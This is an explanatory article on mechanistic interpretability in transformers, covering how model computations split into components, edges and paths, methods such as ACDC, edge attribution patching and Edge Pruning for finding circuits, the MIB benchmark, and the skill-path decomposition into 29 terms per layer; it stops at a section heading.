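# Isolating a single skill as a linear path through a transformer's components

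## How a transformer's work divides into components, edges and paths

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained neural network does by breaking its internal computations into parts. Much of their work concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. One aim is to find the parts of a model that produce a given skill, which is a general ability the model uses on many different inputs, such as repeating an earlier pattern.

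Researchers usually try to isolate a skill by finding a circuit graph, a subset of the model's parts and the connections between them that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. In *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead proposed the skill path, a single chain of parts that recurs when inputs require the skill and is absent when they do not. Both rely on the same account of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

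### The residual stream and what adds to it

Much of the literature on circuits uses GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that is tiny by present standards. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). The model first turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, called the token's embedding. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every head and MLP adds its output.

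Nothing overwrites the stream. Leaving aside constant terms and a vector that marks each position, its final value is a plain sum:

final stream = token embedding + outputs of 144 heads + outputs of 12 MLPs

A final matrix, the unembedding, converts this sum into logits, one score for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so each head and each MLP adds its own contribution to every logit. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows this decomposition in full.

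An attention head moves information from one token position to another. From the stream at the current position the head computes a query vector, and from the stream at every position up to and including that one it computes a key vector. The product of query and key gives a score for each position, and a function named softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then passes the weighted streams through a fixed matrix, W_OV, and adds the result to the current position:

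head output at position i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W_OV

Here xⱼ is the stream at position j. The weights aᵢⱼ (the attention pattern) determine which tokens the head reads, and W_OV determines what it copies from them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, stresses that these two jobs are separable.

An MLP works on each position separately, so it cannot move information between tokens. One matrix expands the position's 768 numbers to four times as many, an activation function (GELU in GPT-2) transforms each of them, and a second matrix reduces the result back to 768. MLPs contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

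A transformer's components are usually its attention heads and MLPs, which read from and write to the residual stream. An edge is the contribution that one component's output makes to a later component's input. Since all components share one stream, each has an edge to every component in later layers. A path is a chain of components in which each feeds the next.

### Three nonlinear operations

The additive picture is incomplete because three operations are not linear, meaning that their output for a sum of inputs does not always equal the sum of their outputs for each input.

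Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so raising one token's score lowers the weight on all the others. GELU is nonlinear, so doubling its input from 1 to 2 more than doubles its output, from about 0.84 to about 1.95. If one head adds 1 to an MLP neuron's input and another subtracts 1, and the input is otherwise 0, the neuron outputs 0, but its outputs for the two contributions separately add up to about 0.68. Before each attention layer and each MLP, LayerNorm subtracts the stream vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the size of any one contribution after the division depends on everything else in the stream.

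Softmax and LayerNorm are the easier nonlinearities to work around. Elhage and colleagues run the model once, record the attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns frozen. In a model without MLPs, and with LayerNorm set aside, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens. This linearity holds only for the input that supplied the patterns. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) points out that the unfrozen map from input to output stays nonlinear. Elhage and colleagues handle LayerNorm by folding everything except the division into neighbouring matrices and treating the division as a scale factor that changes with the input. This makes paths through different sets of layers harder to compare.

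An MLP can't be treated the same way because of its activation function. Elhage and colleagues expected that understanding an MLP would require working out what its individual neurons represent. They had much less success with this than with attention heads, which is partly why most of their analysis leaves MLPs out.

### Multiplying out the layers

Take a model with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs. Freeze the attention patterns and ignore LayerNorm. Write h₁ and h₂ for everything the two heads do to the stream. After the first layer the stream is x + h₁(x). The second head acts on that whole sum, so the final stream is

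x + h₁(x) + h₂(x + h₁(x))

and because h₂ is now linear, it splits:

x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + h₂(h₁(x))

Each of the four terms is one path from input to output. The term x is the direct path, in which the token's embedding goes straight to the unembedding. It can reflect only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The terms h₁(x) and h₂(x) each pass through one head. In h₂(h₁(x)), h₂ moves information that h₁ has already moved. Elhage and colleagues call this pair a virtual attention head because it behaves like one head with its own attention pattern. With 12 heads per layer, the same expansion has 169 terms: one direct path, 24 paths through one head and 144 through two.

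A path can have a term in the expansion and still matter little. Elhage and colleagues reran a trained two-layer model several times, keeping its recorded attention patterns fixed. They replaced head outputs with ones saved from earlier runs to limit how many heads a path could cross. Removing the virtual heads changed the model's loss (its prediction error) very little, while the paths through single heads mattered much more.

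Freezing also hides part of the computation. The second head's queries and keys come from a stream that already contains the first head's output, so the first head can change where the second one attends. Elhage and colleagues call it Q-composition when one head's output feeds another's queries, K-composition when it feeds the keys, and V-composition when it feeds the content that the other head copies. The four terms above include only V-composition. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) expands the queries and keys too, which gives ten terms for two layers, but warns that the longer sum is not strictly true because softmax does not act on each term separately.

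With MLPs the trouble reaches the four-term sum itself. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use a small network with two layer functions, f₀ and f₁, whose output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

Four routes still lead from input to output, but the formula has only three terms, because the route that enters f₁ directly and the route that goes through f₀ first both pass through the same f₁. If f₁ is an MLP, ordinary algebra can't determine how much of its output comes from each route. The four routes therefore no longer correspond to separate quantities that add up to the output, unless someone linearises the MLP or adds a correction.

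### How many paths there are

Chen and colleagues divide each layer of GPT-2 small in a way that makes counting simple. A path can skip the layer (1 way), go through one head (12 ways), go through the MLP (1 way), or go through a head and then the MLP (12 ways). That makes 26 options per layer, and over 12 layers

26¹² ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁶ paths

before anyone distinguishes token positions. At a million paths a second, trying each of them once would take about 3,000 years.

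The same model has only 32,491 edges if a head's query, key and value inputs count as separate endpoints, according to *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026). Separating these inputs for paths too raises the options per layer to 74 and the total number of paths to about 2.7 × 10²². *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (2024) counts only chains with exactly one head in every layer, which gives a smaller total of 8.9 × 10¹² for 12 layers of 12 heads. Under any of these definitions, the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so an expansion into paths is useful only if a small number of them account for most of the model's output.

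### Induction, the standard example

Induction is the skill of continuing a repeated sequence, such as predicting "B" after "A B ... A". GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" or "ancy" when given only the token "N", but it assigns "athan" a much higher probability when given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head attends to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current one, and it raises that token's logit. In its simplest form the mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

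1. At the position of B, a previous-token head reads the token before it and adds to the stream the information that A came just before.
2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer forms a query that amounts to "A". The key at B's position now carries "A came just before", so the two match and the head attends to B.
3. The induction head copies B into the stream at the second A, and the logit of B goes up.

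One layer of attention is not enough. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that the streams at B and at the second A start with nothing in common to match on.

Three chains meet in the induction head. One runs from the first A through the previous-token head into the key, one runs from the second A into the query, and one runs from B into the value. The common shorthand, "a previous-token head feeds an induction head", describes only the first. If the attention patterns are frozen, the expansion into paths shows B's token going through the induction head to the logits. That path does not include the previous-token head, even though it helped determine where the induction head attends.

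The simple mechanism is also only part of what trained models do. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested it on a two-layer, attention-only model with eight heads per layer. On their scale, 100% means that the chosen paths give the same loss as the full model on every example, and 0% means they do no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant. The three simple chains together scored 28.2%, and adding short detours through other first-layer heads raised the score to 48.6%. In larger models, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy whole words or concepts, in addition to those that copy single tokens. When they disabled the token-level heads, the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

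### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

The evidence for claims like these comes from ablation, which means removing a component, edge or path by replacing its value, then measuring how the output changes. There are four common replacements.

| Replacement | Where the value comes from | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Everything the part contributes, including what never varies |
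| Noise | A run with random noise added to the input embeddings | Much of the signal, in a way that is hard to control |
| Mean | The part's average output over many inputs | Whatever varies across those inputs |
| Patching | The part's output on one different, matched input | Whatever differs between the two inputs |

Replacing a part's output with zeros or noise can push a model far from its normal activations, so a drop in performance may reflect that disruption more than the loss of the part. Patching in the output from a matched input disturbs the model less. For induction, the matched input could be the same text with the first A changed, so that nothing repeats.

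The effect of an ablation also depends on what the researcher replaces. A new value for a component reaches everything downstream, while a new value for an edge reaches only one receiving component. To ablate a path, the researcher gives every route through the network its own copy of the input and changes one copy. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes this as often intractable because there are so many routes.

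These choices can change which parts count as belonging to a circuit. Miller and colleagues show this on a toy transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries nothing useful except token positions. Positions are the same in every input, so patching the edge does no harm and makes it look dispensable, but zeroing it removes the positions and breaks the model. Patching can fail in a real model for the same reason. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that patching made good scores easier to get but gave less complete circuits than mean ablation, because it misses any part whose activity is the same in both inputs of a pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly defines a circuit as a small subgraph sufficient to reproduce a behaviour "under specified interventions".

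Faithfulness is the degree to which a part of the model, run alone with everything else ablated, reproduces the whole model's output. A common version scores performance on a task and normalises it:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted)

where "corrupted" is the full model's score on altered inputs that lack the cue it needs. A value of 1 means complete recovery, but nothing keeps the value between 0 and 1. Wu and Barez report a circuit that scored 2.15 on a multiple-choice question, because the full model did hardly better on the real question than on the corrupted one. Miller and colleagues re-examined the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Its discoverers had reported 87%, on a related measure. Other reasonable choices of ablation gave figures above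 100% or below 0%.

Even a steady score would not show that a part is specific to one task, because the part could be necessary for all of them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. With one extraction method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks; with another, the difference was 5.4 points. A graph can therefore reproduce a behaviour without isolating the skill behind it. A single path is a narrower description, but induction requires three paths to meet, and an MLP can merge paths so that none has a separate contribution. It is therefore unclear whether a skill is a graph, a path or neither.

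## The view that a skill is a graph of components

The argument for describing a skill as a graph is that components combine in ways a single path can't show. In the induction example, three chains meet in one head, and none of them produces the prediction alone. A description that follows one chain leaves out the inputs that join it from other components. It also leaves out parallel routes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one to succeed. Either circuit would reproduce the output, but someone who had found only one would wrongly expect the model to fail without it.

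Researchers who work with circuit graphs also expect them to be faithful. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) argue in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that faithfulness justifies studying a circuit in place of the whole model, since an unfaithful circuit can mislead researchers.

### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues worked out by hand the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), which Miller and colleagues later re-examined. In this task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On 100,000 such sentences, built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56 logits.

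One can solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking at each stage for heads that affected the ones they had already found. They identified 26 of the model's 144 heads, which play seven roles.

| Role | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
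| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first and pass on similar information |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last word, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
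| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly idle, but copy the name if the name movers are gone |

The duplicate-token and induction heads both feed the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John), which alter the queries of the name movers so that they attend to "Mary". Induction heads usually predict the next word, but here they supply a position.

The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, which name occurred twice and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing those heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. Reversing only the position signal lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favoured "John". Reversing both signals lowered it to −3.16. A weighted sum of the two signals predicted the results with an average error of 7% of the original difference.

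Wang and colleagues measured the circuit's faithfulness by mean ablation, taking the averages over sentences that used the same templates but three unrelated names. This kept the grammar and removed the repeated name. They also set two further criteria. A circuit is minimal if every head in it matters to the score, at least once some other heads are gone. It is complete if it keeps behaving like the model when both lose the same heads. Writing F for the average logit difference, C for the circuit, M for the model and K for any set of heads in the circuit, completeness requires

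|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| to be small for every K

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, was about as faithful as the full one, but removing random sets of heads showed that it was incomplete. The full circuit passed that test but failed a harder one, in which a search for the most damaging sets found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original difference.

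The circuit did lead to a correct prediction about new inputs. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name too should make it prefer the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a third "John" instead lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit. They also left the MLPs in place throughout, although the model can't do the task without the ones after the first layer.

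### Pruning one edge at a time

Work of this kind is slow, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for edges. The researcher still chooses the behaviour, a set of prompts that show it, a matched set of corrupted prompts that do not, and a threshold τ. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), then proceeds as follows:

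1. Start with the whole graph and visit its components in order, from the output back to the input.
2. At each component, take one incoming edge and replace its value with the one it has on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the reduced graph's predictions now lie from the full model's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
4. If the divergence rose by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

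On the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small should continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

ACDC's result depends on the measure the researcher chooses to preserve. With logit difference on the IOI task, the algorithm missed the negative name movers, because deleting them improves the score. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. The order of deletion can matter too, since each deletion changes the graph in which the algorithm tests the next edge.

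### Estimating the effect of every edge at once

ACDC runs the model again for each edge, which becomes impractical for large models. CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model from Meta, has 3.88 million edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the repeated runs with an estimate from calculus. For an edge from component u to component v, edge attribution patching (EAP) computes

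estimated change in L = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

Here L is the loss, zᵤ is u's output on the clean prompt and z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted one. The first factor is the change that patching would make, and the second is the sensitivity of the loss to a small change at that point. Two forward passes and one backward pass give both factors for every edge in the model. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

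The formula assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from the clean value to the corrupted one, which is often untrue in a nonlinear network. Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching on a small model that completes Python documentation and found a weak match (R² = 0.27). Even so, EAP recovered the circuits that researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

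Resemblance to a hand-found circuit was a poor guide to faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues tested EAP on subject–verb agreement, where "The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are". With budgets of 100 and 200 edges, many of the heads EAP chose received no input from the rest of the circuit, and removing them left nothing. Its circuits stayed completely unfaithful until the budget reached 1,000 edges. The other methods gave a high score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which the task needs.

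Part of the trouble is that a gradient can be close to zero at the clean prompt even when a large change would matter. A head that already puts nearly all its attention on one token, for instance, barely responds to a slight change in that token's key, but loses the token altogether if the key changes completely. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several points between the two prompts, a technique known as integrated gradients. Their variant, EAP-IG, scores an edge as

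(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂(input of v), for k = 1 to m

and takes the k-th gradient at a blend of the two prompts' embeddings, x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), where x is the clean prompt and x′ the corrupted one. Five steps were enough. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP's faithfulness on all six tasks they tried, though on IOI both levelled off at about 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits from real patching soon passed 0.8.

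### Learning which edges to keep

All of these scores treat edges one at a time, or in ACDC's case one after another. Two edges that back each other up can both look dispensable. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, choose the edges jointly instead. They freeze the model's weights and give each edge from j to i a mask zⱼᵢ between 0 and 1, so that component i receives

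Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ · yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) · ỹⱼ]

where yⱼ is component j's output in the current run and ỹⱼ its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 patches it. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the number of open edges down towards a target. At the end each mask becomes 0 or 1.

On a version of IOI with 30 templates, Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. It also exactly recovered the circuits of two toy transformers compiled from known programs, for which the correct circuits were known. In CodeLlama-13B, Bhaskar and colleagues found two circuits for evaluating Boolean expressions, one from prompts with written instructions and the other from prompts with worked examples. Each matched the full model's performance with about 0.04%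 of its edges, or about 1,500. The larger circuit contained 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, and each circuit worked well on the other's prompts. This is good evidence that a graph can capture something more general than one style of prompt.

### How MIB scores a circuit

These methods were hard to compare because each paper chose its own tasks, circuit sizes and version of faithfulness. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and grade-school science questions in four models, from GPT-2 small to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each prompt comes with fixed corrupted versions.

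A method must supply circuits at several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. MIB computes the faithfulness f of each one and plots it against the proportion k of edges kept. It then takes two areas from the curve:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk  (integrated circuit performance ratio, higher is better)

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk  (integrated circuit–model distance, 0 is best)

A method scores well on CPR if it finds components that help with the task, whereas scoring well on CMD requires matching the model, including components that hurt, such as the negative name movers. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size, its CPR would be 1.5, a good score, but its CMD would be 0.5 because the circuits do better than the model they are supposed to explain. CMD is the more relevant measure for determining what mechanism a model uses.

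Both areas weight all values of k equally, so circuits with fewer than 2% of the edges account for only about 2% of the score. Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, as are most people who want to interpret a circuit. A low CMD therefore doesn't guarantee that circuits this small are good.

### Where the methods stand

The table gives some of the CMD scores that Mueller and colleagues reported. The method in the last row, information flow routes, involves no ablation and keeps an edge if the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input.

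| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Llama 3.1 | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients on whole components | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark, although plain EAP beat it on some tasks. Patching every edge directly, which the gradient methods approximate, scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.49 on the same task in Qwen 2.5, a small model from Alibaba. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: the method's slowness limited them to fewer examples, and the effects of single edges don't reliably predict the effect of removing many at once.

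They also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit and checked which methods ranked the circuit's edges highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, EAP-IG scored 0.71. A slower variant that blends components' activations instead of the prompts' embeddings scored 0.81, and real patching scored only 0.28. So the method that best reproduces a model's behaviour may not be the best at finding the mechanism.

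Later methods have improved on these baselines, but the field has not settled on one approach. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition built on MIB in which combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Another method, RelP, changes how gradients pass through the model's nonlinear operations. On Llama 3.1, it had the best CMD on three tasks and the second-best on the other two, according to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). By July 2026, one software library, *CircuitKIT* (2026), offered thirteen discovery algorithms.

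The choice between CPR and CMD can decide which method looks better. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compares a new method, JunTaLearner, with MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. It did worse on CMD, averaging about 0.92 against about 0.24 for JunTaLearner. Even random edges had a better CMD than MAttr in the 2025 results. EAP-IG averaged about 0.06 in 2025, but that score isn't directly comparable with JunTaLearner's because EAP-IG selects edges, while JunTaLearner selects whole components and MIB counts all of each component's outgoing edges toward the circuit's size. The best 2025 method that selected whole components averaged about 0.31.

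### Token positions

Wang and colleagues specified where in the sentence each head acts, but the automated methods above add up an edge's scores over all token positions and then keep the edge everywhere or nowhere. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) identify two errors this causes. An edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can have a total near zero, and an edge with a small effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

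They measured both errors with EAP on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Preventing the cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while switching to a different sample of sentences changed 3.9%. For the second error, the corresponding figures were 17.5% and 3.6%. Their method scores each edge separately at each position and adds edges that run between positions through a head's queries, keys and values. It reached similar faithfulness on Greater-Than with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

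Real sentences vary in length, so position 5 may hold a verb in one and a name in another. Haklay and colleagues handle this with a schema, which is a list of labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", that every example shares. They had a language model write and apply the schemas, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-written schemas. The spans must come in the same order in every example, which excludes much ordinary text.

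### Circuits for a single prompt

Wu and Barez drop the dataset and look for the circuit behind one answer to one prompt. Wu and Barez call this a query circuit. Ordinary faithfulness is unstable on single prompts, as their circuit with a score of 2.15 showed, so they use a bounded measure, normalised deviation faithfulness:

NDF = 1 − min(|model − circuit| / |model − corrupted|, 1)

where the words stand for the same scores as in the faithfulness formula, here on a single prompt. An NDF of 1 means that the circuit matches the model exactly. Overshooting costs as much as falling short, and the circuit that scored 2.15 gets 0.

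Gradients from one prompt are noisy, and there is no dataset to average over. Wu and Barez therefore write nine paraphrases of the prompt, use EAP-IG to extract a circuit from each of the ten versions, and keep the circuit with the highest NDF on the original. They tested this on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, with a version of Llama 3.2 that has 386,713 edges. Circuits with 1.3% of the edges reached an average NDF of 0.6. EAP-IG on the original prompt alone needed 51.7% of the edges to match that score.

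Choosing the circuit with the best NDF out of ten and then reporting that NDF makes the result look better than it is. But a separate experiment suggests that NDF does reflect how much a circuit's features affect the model's output. Wu and Barez took 32 sentences on which GPT-2 small showed strong gender bias and switched off the gender-related features they found in each sentence's circuits. Switching off those in the highest-scoring circuit reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the lowest-scoring circuit.

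Wu and Barez also compared the circuits from one IOI prompt and its paraphrases with a circuit averaged over 1,000 prompts. Each circuit had 500 edges, and 66 edges appeared in all of them, which Wu and Barez take as a sign of a shared core. But most of each circuit lay outside that core, even though every prompt called for the same skill.

### What a dataset puts into its graph

A circuit graph keeps whatever the model needs for the prompts used to find it, and those prompts may require more than one skill. Suppose a researcher studies induction with prompts such as "3 + 4 = 7, 3 + 4 =". The model could reach "7" by copying the earlier answer or by adding. If the corrupted prompts change every number, they remove the information both mechanisms use, so a faithful graph may have to include both. Requiring the graph to be minimal would not exclude the addition edges, because they are necessary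 for these prompts.

The usual remedy is to choose the corrupted prompts carefully. If they change only the first sum, the components that add the final 3 and 4 receive nearly the same input in both runs, so patching them has little effect and most of them drop out of the circuit. Wang and colleagues also kept grammar out of the IOI circuit by using corrupted sentences with the same structure as the originals. Mueller and colleagues say that the corrupted input largely defines the task.

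This works only for effects that the researcher has thought of and can hold fixed. Conmy and colleagues therefore advise choosing a clearly defined behaviour, because a vague one yields a mixture of circuits that is harder to interpret. IOI is about as clearly defined as a language task can be, yet its graph combines detecting a repeated name, induction and copying, without showing where one ends and the next begins. With skill paths, Chen and colleagues try to separate such mixtures afterwards by subtracting the effects that also appear when the skill is not needed.

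## The view that a skill is a set of linear paths

In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from circuit graphs and try to remove everything that a single skill does not explain. They look for chains of components that recur in the graphs of inputs that require the skill, and discard chains that usually appear without the skill too. The remaining chains are the skill paths, which together form a skill graph. The paper, from the AAAI conference, revises the 2024 preprint in which the same four researchers introduced the idea.

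### Two complaints against circuit graphs

One complaint about circuit graphs is that they include skills other than the one under study, particularly when the prompts come from real text. For example, Chen and colleagues describe an induction dataset in which some prompts also contain sums or multiple-choice questions. They report that drawing prompts at random from several domains doesn't solve the problem. Task accuracy can't reveal it, because a graph with the extra parts still gives the right answers.

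The other complaint is that most methods ablate one component or edge at a time, which can give misleading results when components depend on each other. Chen and colleagues take two cases from the interpretability researcher Aaron Mueller. In preemption, one component does a job that another would have done in its absence, so ablating the first changes little. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are an example. In non-transitivity, one component affects a second and the second affects the output, yet the first seems to have no effect on the output. Suppose head u causes head v to add 1 to the answer's logit, while u's own output lowers that logit by 1. Ablating u then leaves the logit unchanged, so a search over components would discard u even though the chain from u to v matters.

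Chen and colleagues think that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' path patching has the same weakness, because it also replaces the value of a component or an edge. They want to measure the effect of a whole chain. This is difficult because the MLP merges the chains that reach it, so their first step is meant to separate those chains.

### Splitting each layer into 29 terms

In each layer of GPT-2 small, the MLP receives the stream x that entered the layer plus the attention output a. Its activation function prevents anyone from splitting mlp(a + x) into mlp(a) and mlp(x), so Chen and colleagues add a compensation term:

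mlp(a + x) = mlp(a) + mlp(x) + Cps

The term Cps is the difference between the two sides when it is left out. The attention output is a sum over 12 heads, and splitting that sum requires another compensation term. The whole layer then consists of 29 terms, numbered from 0.

| Index | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Self | The stream that entered the layer, unchanged |
| C1–C12 | Attention | The output of each head |
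| C13 | MLP | The MLP's response to the incoming stream alone |
| C14–C25 | Attention + MLP | The MLP's response to each head's output alone |
| C26 | Compensation | The MLP's response to all the heads together, minus its responses to each head |
| C27 | Compensation | The MLP's response to everything, minus its response to the stream and its response to all the heads together |
| C28 | Bias | Constant terms |

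If we ignore weights and LayerNorm, an MLP neuron might receive 1 from the stream, 2 from one head and −1 from another. Its total input is then 2, for which GELU gives 1.95.

- The separate responses are 0.84 to the stream, 1.95 to the first head and −0.16 to the second.
- The heads together supply 1, for which GELU gives 0.84, so C26 is 0.84 − (1.95 − 0.16) = −0.95.
- C27 is 1.95 − 0.84 − 0.84 = 0.27.

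The five numbers add up as they should: 0.84 + 1.95 − 0.16 − 0.95 + 0.27 = 1.95. They would do so for any function, since each compensation term is defined as whatever is missing, so the sum does not show whether the pieces correspond to separate effects in the model. In this example, one compensation term is larger than the neuron's response to the stream.

Chen and colleagues call the decomposition lossless, meaning that the 29 terms add up exactly to the layer's output:

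LMₗ(X) = Σᵢ Cⁱ, for i = 0 to 28

The printed formulas don't quite achieve this. An MLP adds a constant vector to its input before applying the activation function, but the printed bias term applies the activation function to that constant alone. The results differ because the function is nonlinear. This is easy to fix, because a compensation term could absorb the difference too.

The formulas for C14 to C25 apply LayerNorm to each head's output separately before the MLP. LayerNorm rescales its input to a standard size, so multiplying a head's output by ten doesn't change the MLP's response to it. The compensation terms make up the difference in the total, but the head's own term no longer reflects the strength of its output.

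### The functional component

Leaving out the compensation and bias terms, Chen and colleagues write a layer in the notation of Elhage and colleagues:

output = (Id + Σₕ Aʰ ⊗ Wʰ_OV + Id ⊗ W_MLP + Σₕ Aʰ ⊗ W_MLP Wʰ_OV) · X

The factor before each ⊗ acts across token positions, and the factor after it acts on the vector at each position. Aʰ is the attention pattern of head h, and Id is the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. The four parts correspond to the kinds of route through a layer: skip, head, MLP, and head then MLP. W_MLP stands for the MLP's whole nonlinear operation, although it is written like a matrix.

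Chen and colleagues then give every part except the first the same form:

component output = f(X) · W

Here W is a matrix fixed by training, and f is a nonlinear function of the input. For an attention head, f(X) is the weighted sum of the streams it attends to, softmax((XW_Q)(XW_K)ᵀ)X, and W is W_OV. For the MLP, f(X) is the activation function applied to XW_M1, where W_M1 expands the input. W is W_M2, which reduces the result back to the input's size. When a head feeds the MLP, f includes the head and the activation function, and W is still W_M2.

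Chen and colleagues interpret W as a memory acquired in training, an idea from Geva and colleagues' 2021 work on MLP layers. They interpret f as the function that determines how much of this memory to read. A unit of this form is called a functional component, or a "memory circuit" in earlier versions of the work, and each layer has 25 of them, C1 to C25. Chen and colleagues describe the components as independent, but C13 to C25 all use the same W_M1 and W_M2 and differ in what they feed to the MLP.

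The functional components and C0 are the nodes of the graph from which paths come. Any node can send an edge to any node in a later layer, so 12 layers of 26 nodes give

66 pairs of layers × 26² = 44,616 edges

A path is any directed chain of these edges. One of Chen and colleagues' examples is C1,19 → C2,14 → C6,5, where the first number is the layer, counted from 0. Since C14 to C25 follow the order of the heads, this path passes through the sixth head and the MLP of layer 1, then the first head and the MLP of layer 2, then the fifth head of layer 6. Paths never go through the compensation or bias terms.

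These edges don't distinguish a head's query, key and value inputs, and they don't include token positions. So the edge from a previous-token head to an induction head would look the same whether it fed the induction head's key or supplied the content to copy.

### Pruning ten inputs at a time

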